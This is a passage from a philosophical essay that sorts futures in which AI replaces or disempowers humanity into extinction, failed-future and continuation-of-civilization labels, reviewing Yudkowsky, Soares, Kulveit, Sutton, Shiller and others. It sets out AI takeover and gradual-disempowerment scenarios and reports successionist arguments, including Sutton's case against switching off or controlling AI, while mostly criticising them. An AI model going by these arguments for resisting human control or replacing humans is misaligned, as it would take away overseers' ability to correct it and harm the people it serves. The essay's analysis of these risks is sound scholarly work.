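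Williams asked readers to imagine benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude that things will never go well in our part of the universe until humans are removed. He thought the only question left would then be which side you are on. Applied to future B, his argument means that humans could reasonably oppose the machines without first showing that the machines' civilization would be worse than ours.

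This appeal to loyalty is a strong reply to anyone who claims that humans must step aside for something better. It is weaker as an argument about classification, because loyalty to one's own side explains why humans would fight, not what the resulting future is like. But the people classifying these futures are humans deciding what to do about them, and they may not need terms that also suit the machines.

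Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, also defends concern for the species from a personal standpoint. He argues that exactly when humanity disappears does not matter impersonally, but that people want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children. The machines in future D might do this very well, perhaps better than distant human descendants would. A personal standpoint therefore supports the species-based label only if we want our successors to be human.

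Samuel Scheffler, quoted by Torres, holds that valuing has "a conservative dimension", meaning that if you value a thing, you generally want it to last. Much of what people value is human activity they take part in, and Scheffler lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would disappear with us. He argues that people have reason to want these particular activities to continue, even if other good things would come later.

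How far Scheffler's argument applies depends on who can carry on an activity. People already hand down songs and jokes to strangers born centuries later. The machines in future B have an outlook shaped by human culture, so they might sing our songs and mean them. They would find it harder to continue activities that depend on human bodies and families, such as dancing or raising a child. The argument therefore counts fully against future A and only partly against B and D.

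Johann Frick comes closest to justifying the species-based label. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), he contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity itself has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it produces, so trying to sustain it is the fitting response. The first reason would favour machines if they were happier or more numerous. But things with final value aren't interchangeable. If a fire destroys a great painting, hanging a better one in its place doesn't undo the loss.

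If humanity has final value because of capacities such as reason and moral thought, then machines with those capacities would seem to have it too. But one of two valuable things would still be gone, and even an admirer of the civilization in future B could agree with that. Frick's position remains disputed, and Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against views that ground our reasons in values of this kind. Humanity's having final value also doesn't settle how large the loss is. Someone could accept that the end of humans is a real loss and still think that what follows outweighs it.

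### What successors can't make good

No one needs these theories to see that killing everyone would be terrible. Torres describes it as the consensus view that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it involved suffering or involuntary early death. A violent machine takeover would kill more than eight billion people. The victims might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because they would know that their families and friends were dying too and that everything they had worked for was ending.

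Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. What the successors do can change how bad Being Extinct is, but it can't benefit the people who died or change what happened to them. A definition that counts machines as humans makes the harm to those people harder to express. Torres observes that, under such a definition, a superintelligence that killed every member of our species might have committed something more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

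However, the wrong of killing doesn't support the extinction label in every case. The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction", in which people die out without anyone killing them. Futures A and B are killing-extinctions, while D appears to be a dying-extinction. Torres considers a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that the species dies out over about 120 years. Equivalence views, as Torres calls them, hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of Going Extinct. People who hold such a view, which Torres mostly shares, would not object to this outcome if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced.

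Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct adds something bad of its own. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But he thought so because happiness would be lost, and machines might supply that happiness instead.

The two parts of the case therefore cover different futures. The wrong done to the victims is the more secure part and applies to A and B, but it would apply almost as strongly to a massacre that left a few million survivors. The arguments from Williams, Scheffler and Frick are more controversial, but they can explain why the end of humans in D might also be a loss.

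### Agreement without a theory of machine minds

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, covers events that kill all or almost all humans, whatever the intent behind them. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out infertility and falling birth rates, partly because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. Their taxonomy therefore excludes Future D but includes a massacre with a handful of survivors, even though the species might recover.

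They illustrate each category with a story. In the one about unintentional omnicide, people are arguing by 2028 or 2029 over whether robots are sentient. The debate is hard to settle because owners have trained or asked many of the robots to insist that they are. Some jurisdictions grant certain robots the same rights as humans, and in 2030 unionized robots enter the workforce as legal persons. Machines become the main producers and consumers. Solar panels then become more profitable than farmland, food runs short, and most of the remaining humans starve. Machines kill those who rebel. The story leaves open whether the robots are sentient, but the outcome is classified as omnicide either way.

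Calling it extinction could be useful because people can agree on it without agreeing about machine consciousness. Someone who is certain that machines can't feel anything and someone who thinks they probably can may disagree completely about what the robots' civilization is worth, but both can recognize the mass starvation and want to prevent it. Critch and Tsimerman don't make this argument, but it fits their stated aim of making such scenarios common knowledge. They want this because large institutions need some public support before they can take preventive measures.

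This kind of agreement excludes people who would welcome the outcome. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, one of the terrorists' motives is a wish for AI to make a fresh start without humanity's flaws. The agreement may also break down over solutions. Critch and Tsimerman expect most solutions to involve balancing security and liberty for AI systems as well as humans. Someone who thinks machines can suffer will probably accept fewer restrictions on them, so the disagreement about machine minds would again matter when choosing a solution.

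### Gradual evolution, and putting A with B

A species-based definition has trouble with slow change. The IEET essay describes a species called *Gedanken experimentus*, into which humans evolve over millions of years. Its members are wiser, healthier and more altruistic than we are. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, but it is hard to find the catastrophe, and Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. (Greaves also objects to species-based definitions.)

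One response is to track the human lineage instead of the species. Biologists call it "pseudoextinction" when a species disappears only because its descendants have changed enough to need a new name. On this approach, *Gedanken experimentus* isn't a case of extinction, while A, B and D still are, because the machines are not our biological offspring. But it is unclear why biological descent should matter so much. Parents might edit their children's genes so heavily that a new species appears within two generations, or people might gradually replace their brains with electronics. Any line between these cases and future D will look somewhat arbitrary.

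Torres suggests a different fix in the essay, defining the relevant group as the current population or any future population that we care about. This handles *Gedanken experimentus* well, but as with other definitions that include values, people will reach the same verdicts only if they share those values.

It seems simpler to accept that *Homo sapiens* goes extinct in the evolutionary case and to deny that extinction is always a catastrophe. This also helps answer a more serious complaint, that the label groups futures A and B together. The complaint would be a good reason to reject a taxonomy that recorded only extinction, but a taxonomy can also record how much value the future contains. A and B would then have the same entry for extinction but very different entries for value.

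Torres (2015) makes a similar separation in *A New Typology of Risks*, criticizing an earlier scheme for placing "personal", "local", "global" and "transgenerational" on a single scale when the last concerns time and the others concern space. Torres gives time and space separate scales, and also treats extinction as a yes-or-no matter, while the severity of a survivable disaster comes in degrees. The same distinction applies here, since a species is either extinct or not, while the value of a civilization is a matter of degree.

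Separate columns don't show how to weigh one against the other. A funder who could reduce the chance of either A or B, but not both, would find the same entry for each under extinction, so the choice would depend on what the machines' civilization was worth. Future C would be missing from the extinction column, even though its humans have permanently lost any say in what happens.

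## The case for calling it a dystopia or a failed future

Other writers would say that the future has failed, which can be true whether humans are dead or merely powerless. On this view, civilization has not ended, because the machines survive and their civilization expands, but it has permanently lost most of the value it could have had. Bostrom's "flawed realization" and Ord's "unrecoverable dystopia" are both versions of this idea.

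The case covers two quite different futures. In one, machines fill space with things that have no value. In the other, people are still alive, but what happens no longer depends on them.

### Why losing one value might lose nearly everything

The best-known argument that machines would waste the future comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

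The argument starts from the complexity of human values. Yudkowsky (2016, *Complexity of value*) thinks an AI could do the right thing without learning anything further from humans only if its preferences contained a large amount of information, because an AI with only simple preferences would not act acceptably.

The next step is that some of these values depend on each other. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except a dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when there is no friend. A third has every human value except concern for experience itself. It makes real discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last mind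 is possible.)

If the value of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, an AI that missed one part would still achieve 90% of the possible value. But if the parts were multiplied together, missing one would reduce the total to zero. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that at least some of the parts multiply, though he doesn't claim that every possible loss would make a future worthless.

Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that a superintelligence would notice what it lacked and correct itself, because a paperclip maximizer chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, including when it considers changing its goals. He also denies that every intelligent mind would get bored. Exploration is useful to any agent because it might find a better option, but once further searching is no longer worthwhile, most possible agents would settle on the best option they had found and repeat it. He considers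 wanting novelty for its own sake a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

An AI that acquired its goals by accident would probably produce a future that lacked something essential, because a value that no powerful agent wants is unlikely to be realized in any other way. If there were ten essential values and the AI had an independent 90% chance of acquiring each, it would acquire all ten only about 35% of the time. With a 50% chance for each, that falls to about 0.1%.

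The weakest assumption in that calculation is that the values are independent. An AI that learns from human writing encounters friendship, novelty and happiness together, so if it acquires one of these values, it may well acquire the others. The argument may also rule out too much, because people differ in what they value. If every small difference made a future worthless, most people's ideal futures would be worthless to most other people. A supporter can reply that humans share the essential values and disagree about the rest, but an AI with largely human concerns might share the essential ones too.

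The outcome also depends a lot on how far the AI takes its goal. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness could be a good assistant for years, because in ordinary situations it would agree with us about which actions are helpful. It is more likely to disagree with us in situations that nobody trained it for, such as redesigning a galaxy.

Yudkowsky says he has "no problem with the thought of a galactic civilization vastly unlike our own", full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share. To him, that is what the future looks like if things go right. He objects to a universe of paperclips because it contains nothing of this kind, not because he prefers beings like us. He adds that wanting a strange and varied future is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer would not have, so anyone who welcomes such a future has a reason to steer towards it.

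The fragility argument is strong for future A but much less certain for future B. If B's machines enjoy their lives and seek new experiences, they may have inherited enough from human culture. Killing everyone shows that they lack something most people consider essential, but human conquerors have lacked it too, and many of their descendants have had lives well worth living.

### The galaxy after humans

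Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In the supplement's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they predict that a superintelligence would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal, and humanity would die as a result. They add that the book's title does not express complete certainty.

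Another part, *Losing the Future*, describes what might follow. Ten thousand years from now, energy-harvesting structures might surround every star within ten thousand light years, with nobody happy about it. The AI might be making tiny titanium cubes, or pursuing a thousand different goals that all seem bizarre to us.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anything in this region would be conscious. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess computer, which searched for winning moves without feeling pleasure or pain and would not have played more efficiently with them. If consciousness is similarly unnecessary for running a galaxy, an AI would keep consciousness only if it valued it. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and about happy experiences lower still. They call these estimates guesses and say they wouldn't be shocked to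 be wrong.

They also call some happy futures "dystopian", such as one in which an AI fills space with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all feeling as much of it as possible forever. They do so because a preference for happiness is only a fragment of what humans value. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is all that matters, might consider this the best possible future. Whether value is fragile therefore depends partly on which theory of value is true.

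Complexity doesn't guarantee value either. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares tells a parable about an AI that turns galaxies into puppet shows. The puppets vaguely resemble humans, and no two say the same things, so the shows are complex in a technical sense. But nobody is watching, and the AI has no feelings about the shows. Similarly, future A would not have to look as monotonous as a heap of paperclips, and might look like culture from far away.

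Critics doubt that there is good evidence for any of this. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that nobody has observed any step in the predicted progression from self-improving AI to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. He finds that AI has improved smoothly as companies spent more on computing, and that human researchers devised every major new architecture. He also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from surveillance, job losses and the power of a few companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this kind of objection the Distraction Argument.

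A warning can distract people and still be true, so the lack of evidence is the more serious complaint. But El Louadi's record stops in November 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. This helps explain why direct evidence is missing, though it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true. Sienicki and Sienicki reasonably suggest treating such scenarios as exploration, not forecasts, and looking for separate evidence for each step. The criticism mainly concerns how likely future A is, and someone who thinks it extremely unlikely could still agree that it would be a failure.

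### A Disneyland with no children

A society of unconscious machines would be as empty as a future shaped by one AI with a strange goal. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a society "a Disneyland without children". It could keep running and develop new technology, but nobody would be there to enjoy the results.

Today, supply chains end with people who want something that the economy makes. Bostrom's society would have no such people, but its economy could still work. Automated mines might sell metal to automated factories, which would make more equipment for the mines, and trade and output could grow for centuries.

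"Dystopia" is an odd word for future A because it suggests miserable inhabitants, and once the killing is over, nobody there is afraid, trapped or bored. "Failed future" fits better, because a project can fail even if no one is left to be disappointed. But that label judges A by comparison with what could have existed in its place. People who think that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone will reject that comparison and count only the killing and any other harm to actual beings as bad.

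The machines' survival could make A considerably worse than simple extinction. An asteroid that killed every human would leave the rest of the universe to anyone else, while an expanding AI might take it from them. The AI in Soares's parable destroys the stars of young alien civilizations and burns their children to death. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a disaster on Earth could affect at most a few billion galaxies, because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light.

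### How people could lose control without a takeover

A future can also fail while people are still alive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans might lose control of civilization without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. The paper applies the term "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, so an economy or government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Institutions stay aligned partly through people's deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

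Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

This could look like prosperity at first. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI systems in practice, suggests that before humans compete directly with AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values poorly, the economy could drift away from what people want while people still seem to be running it.

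Culture has depended on humans in a similar way. Ideas and customs spread through people, which limits how harmful they can be. A belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear with them, but an ideology that spread among AI systems could survive the ruin of its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence in modern states even though their artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work.

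Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies might be similar. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible end point in which people still vote and hold formal authority but have lost the expertise and standing to challenge machines' decisions.

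Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of these systems fails people, the others may not protect them. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them and was losing its reasons to serve them. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. Each loss of human influence would make the next one harder to resist.

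This could happen without any AI revolting. Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, governments adopt it to keep up with rivals, and individuals may like having a patient friend who is always available. Every AI might do exactly what its user asks, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but command an ever smaller share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford even land, energy or food. The absolute kind could end in human extinction, but they also regard the relative kind as an enormous loss of potential, even if living standards never fall below today's. Almost all economic activity might serve machine projects that humans neither understand nor care about, and humanity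 would no longer be able to direct resources towards its own goals. If that loss is permanent, they consider it an existential catastrophe.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that every feedback loop in the account makes the problem worse, as if people would offer no real opposition. He expects them to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the process, or send countries in different directions. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people must still decide to walk through.

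Jedlička is right that the outcome isn't inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim it is, since they think people can still intervene, but they expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who don't. Neither side settles what would happen in the end. Opposition seems very likely, but it could fail, and even a century-long defeat might not be permanent.

This account also withstands much of El Louadi's criticism. He accepts job losses and the concentration of computing power as observable risks, and these are plausible early stages of gradual disempowerment. Someone who considers a sudden AI takeover far-fetched could still take future C seriously.

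### Comfortable and powerless

The people in future C might not feel wronged. They could be healthy, rich and entertained, and might find it ridiculous to call their world a dystopia.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people living under superintelligent machines would be unfree however well the machines treated them. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please, without having to answer to your interests or opinions, even if they never do. A pet with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only because the owner allows it. People can check a government by contesting its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrowing it. They probably couldn't check a superintelligence this way, so Sparrow calls life as its pets dystopian even if the machine is friendly.

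In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same reasoning would count against God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in our lives, and we couldn't overthrow God either. Anyone who would be glad if such a God existed must therefore reject some part of Sparrow's argument. This suggests that many people would accept domination by a ruler whose goodness they could count on, though it doesn't show that domination is harmless. People in future C couldn't safely assume that the machines were good.

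Sparrow's argument also doesn't fully fit gradual disempowerment. A pet has an owner who could choose to interfere, but a sprawling machine economy might have nobody in charge, so people could be powerless in it without having a master.

Another reply is that contentment proves little if machines shape what people want. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-made culture could become so stimulating that it reliably overrides human judgment. People who grew up with it might never miss the influence that earlier generations had. But people today didn't choose the cultures that shaped them either, and hardly anyone has a noticeable effect on the course of civilization. If that were enough to make a life bad, most lives so far would have been bad.

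The case against C is therefore stronger as a claim about humanity as a whole than about how the lives of people in C go. Humanity could have shaped an enormous future, and in C it can't. How much is lost depends on what the machines do with that future. If they create little of value, C fails for much the same reason as A. If they build a civilization full of good lives, C is a failure only if it matters that humans, or successors they chose, direct that civilization.

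## The case for calling it a continuation of civilization

Nobody who was alive in 1850 is alive now, but people still see modern science, law and literature as continuing what existed then, because each generation taught the next. Supporters of the "continuation" label think machines could be one more generation, in which case human civilization would continue even if none of its members were human.

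Someone can call a future a continuation of civilization without praising it, since a country that falls under a cruel government is still the same country. But most people who argue for the label would welcome or at least accept the change, a view known as successionism. They often merge three claims that could each be held separately: that AI will replace humans, that this would be acceptable, and that it would be good.

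In *The future of AI*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2026) suggests that AI can be seen as the "inevitable next big step" in the development of the universe, and that people should then embrace it with courage and pride. But being inevitable doesn't make something a reason for pride. Most people want to delay death, for example, even though it is inevitable.

### Whether it will happen

Sutton, who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that control will inevitably pass to AIs or to humans enhanced by AI. His argument has four steps. No single body speaks for humanity or decides how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level and will go on to build superintelligence. Over time, the most intelligent beings will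 tend to gain resources and power.

The first step is hard to dispute, and it makes a permanent halt to AI development difficult. But countries have sometimes held back from a technology without a world government forcing them to. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since the 1990s, yet nobody has credibly shown a cloned human baby. AI is far more profitable than cloning, so this comparison shows only that restraint is possible. The last step works only if the gap in ability is very large, like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because the cleverest humans rarely end up in charge.

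Even if every step of the argument holds, it does not show that machines would replace humans. Humans could lose power but survive, as in future C, and a world run by enhanced humans would not be a machine civilization.

Some people building AI reject the premise of inevitability. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry in 2026 to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is bound to arrive. He wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, but thought a better outcome would probably require the whole industry to change course. Sutton could reply that he doesn't expect such coordination.

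### Whether it would be acceptable

People who argue for accepting machine successors often compare them to children. The roboticist Hans Moravec developed this comparison in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit genes from their parents, but they also inherit culture, which accounts for most of the difference between a modern city and a camp of hunter-gatherers. Moravec expected machines to inherit human culture without human genes. Once machines could design and build their own successors, culture would keep developing without human bodies or genes. He thought people could take pride in such machines as their descendants.

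AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which makes this idea easier to take literally. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports meeting a researcher from a major AI company who said it would be okay if no humans survived. He reasoned that because AIs have learned from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on.

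However, an AI can learn from a culture without carrying it on. The AI in future A might know every novel ever written and use this knowledge only to predict what its victims will do. Today's systems learn from human data, but Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience. If he is right, the successors he looks forward to could be shaped less by human writing than current chatbots are.

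Sutton also compares AI to children, and he uses the comparison to argue against controlling it. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". These remarks explain why he might not mourn the species, but they don't address the killing, which would be wrong even if DNA had no special importance, because the victims would be people.

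Sutton told Patel that we partly choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Patel replied that Nazis were human, and that nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. He added that anyone who thinks the world is in a bad state, as he does, has less reason to fear change. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind of change was coming.

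Patel seems right that even if machines are our kin in some real sense, whether they should have power over us is still an open question.

Sutton also thinks it rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, and he would prefer people to focus on their own lives and families. This modesty is appealing, but it counts at least as strongly against building superintelligence, because few actions would impose more on the future than replacing everyone in it.

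The economist Robin Hanson has a better argument for acceptance. Even if nobody ever built advanced AI, humans would still change, and after a hundred thousand years of new customs and genetic engineering, our biological descendants might have values we would find baffling or repellent. A villager from the year 1000 would probably find ours shocking already. Hanson concludes that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future in general. Anyone who would accept strange biological descendants as continuing our civilization therefore needs a reason other than strangeness to exclude machines.

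One could worry about both. The two cases also differ, since biological descendants would probably remain conscious and may keep some very old emotions, such as affection for their young, whereas machines might have neither. Slow change also gives people time to argue about a new value before their grandchildren take it for granted. Hanson's argument therefore works against the complaint that machines would have unfamiliar values, but not against the worries about consciousness, speed and force.

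### Whether it would be good

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes the stronger claim that humans should arrange their own replacement. His argument can be set out in four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
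2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human flaws such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. Land, energy and raw materials would support better lives if they went to these artificial beings.
4. If a comparatively small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of future generations much better, we should make it, even if different individuals come to exist as a result.

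He concludes that once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. He rules out force and suicide. The human population would dwindle over generations as people had artificial children instead of biological ones, and the last humans would have those children for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty, and says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

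Shiller calls the fourth premise the Future Beneficence Principle, and defends it by starting from a claim most people accept, that it would be wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by continuing to heat the planet. But climate policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who suffer in a hotter world would never have existed in a cooler one, and we can't have made them worse off. If the choice is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a future with less well-being when a better one was available. That reason applies equally to passing up a great improvement.

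Shiller replies in detail to three objections. The first is that imperfections give human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whichever imperfections help, and that it would be surprising if humans happened to have exactly the right ones. The second is that we should improve humans instead. He answers that designing a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing an old one, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He says that artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and that a token number of people could remain in small communities.

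He regards machine consciousness as perhaps the most controversial part of his first premise, but the third premise looks weakest for a civilization that spreads through space, because his argument concerns the resources of one planet. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so machines that settled it could leave our solar system to eight billion humans, a token number on that scale, and give up about one hundred-billionth of the stars.

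A strict utilitarian could reply that even this tiny share might support a vast number of excellent artificial lives. But the fourth premise applies only when we would lose comparatively little, and many people would consider the end of humanity an enormous loss, even if nobody suffered. If a large enough future made any loss count as small, the principle would require almost unlimited sacrifices, and far fewer people would accept it.

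Shiller's argument also assumes that designers can give artificial minds the traits they want. This assumption rules out misalignment, so the argument supports at most a version of future D. Shiller accepts that some readers will treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They might deny that we could create artificial minds or know that we had, claim that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little.

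Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, makes good design a condition of his position. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer that it determine the future. It would have to be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and generating new kinds of experience. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks why we shouldn't pass the flame to a better torch if one became available.

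In Vox, Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is close to Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to our own species. Faggella could reply that a conscious machine would also be someone, so its life could have value to it. The objection is stronger against his claim that humans should step aside, because the machines' lives could be valuable to them without giving us any reason to give up ours.

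### How influential the idea is

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. Since then, successionism has gained an organized following. According to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), Faggella held a "Worthy Successor" symposium in a San Francisco mansion for about a hundred people. He held another, which Samuel attended, that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, as were people from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI.

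Vox also traces the idea's growth to effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 to speed up technological progress. Verdon wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Prominent investors have associated themselves with it, but some may only want technology to advance quickly.

It is hard to tell how many people would accept replacement, partly because people who attend a symposium don't necessarily agree with its organizer. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Other guests hoped to enhance humans or merge them with AI rather than replace them. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier estimates that only a small number of people hold successionist beliefs, but that they have very influential positions.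 In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes a milder attitude among a minority in the industry, whom she calls "successionist-lite", meaning that they are indifferent to AIs running things or mildly in favour of it.

Public statements from AI companies have moved in the other direction. As The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* recounts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He hoped people would merge with AI rather than fade away. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that help people, "not entities to replace them". His views may have changed, or he may have chosen his words for a more worried public.

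### Motives, consent and the machines that people build

In October 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, Jan Kulveit, offered a psychological explanation for the spread of successionism. Many people who work on AI have heard the arguments that it could kill everyone, which conflicts uncomfortably with their wish to think of themselves as good. A story in which replacing humanity is noble or inevitable lets them keep their jobs without giving up that self-image, so it can spread whether or not it is true.

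Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but this explanation doesn't show that it is. Some people might believe in AI catastrophe because it is exciting to know a terrible secret, and the danger could still be real. His account does give us a reason to discount successionism's popularity among AI developers if it catches on there, since they have an unusually strong motive to believe it.

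A more direct difficulty is consent, since most people haven't agreed to be replaced and would probably refuse. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future. Both main defenders of replacement accept that consent matters to some extent. Shiller excludes force, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary.

Purely voluntary replacement probably wouldn't end in human extinction. If even a few thousand people kept having children, and nobody stopped them, humanity would survive and might grow again. Humans and machines would most likely share the world unless everyone chose to stop having children. Some people might also stop because a machine economy had made land and food unaffordable, and calling that consent would be misleading.

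The machines people build may also be nothing like the ones successionists admire. Companies build AI to sell it, and a system can be profitable without being conscious or wise. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable because nobody is in charge of humanity as a whole, but that means nobody can make sure the successor is a worthy one. Shiller's argument, by contrast, depends on humans deliberately choosing good successors. If succession will happen regardless of what anyone wants, there is less reason to expect a good successor.

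Sutton would probably reply that central control is the danger, since he argues that we should avoid control based on fear and seek decentralized cooperation with AIs, as we do with people. Cooperation might produce decent machines, but it tends to work best when each side needs something from the other, and humans may have little that a superintelligence needs. Faggella, by contrast, has warned that the current race to build advanced AI is reckless, which suggests that someone can want a worthy successor and still oppose most of what companies are doing now.

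### What makes a successor ours

A machine civilization counts as a continuation of ours only if it has some connection to us. Otherwise, any intelligent species that settled on Earth after humans had gone would also count. Supporters appeal to four kinds of connection, which don't always go together.

Descent is the simplest ground for calling a machine civilization a continuation of ours, since humans made these machines, or made the machines that made them. Inherited culture requires the machines to live by some of what they learned from us, not just store it. Endorsement requires humans to freely accept the machines as heirs, with a fair idea of what they are like. Shared values require the machines to care about much of what we care about, whether or not they learned it from us.

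| Connection | A: worthless goal, no consciousness | B: conquest by conscious machines | D: voluntary handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inherited culture | No, though the AI may store it | Yes | Probably |
| Endorsement | No | No | Yes, if people understood what they were accepting |
| Shared values | No | Many, with a terrible exception | Uncertain |

Descent alone is too easy to satisfy, because it would make even the paperclip civilization in future A a continuation of ours. Requiring endorsement is too strict, since new generations take over without needing the permission of older ones. Medieval Europeans might well have rejected modern Europe, but it still grew out of their civilization. We also can't infer much about what the successors are like from endorsement, since the people in future D could fully approve of machines that turned out to feel nothing.

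Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) suggests some tests of shared values. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and had art, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips. Few goals require music, so music would be better evidence of shared values than science. But shared values alone can't make a civilization a continuation of ours, because aliens who had never heard of us might also love music and treat one another kindly.

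Inherited culture fits the ordinary meaning of "continuation" best. Peoples with no Roman ancestors carried on Roman law and the Latin alphabet, and historians readily call this a continuation of Roman culture. On this criterion, A is not a continuation, but D probably is, and so is B, despite the massacre.

Under the verdict on B, the machines could be our cultural descendants and still have no right to anything they took. Many legal systems similarly stop a murderer from inheriting the victim's property without denying that the two are related.

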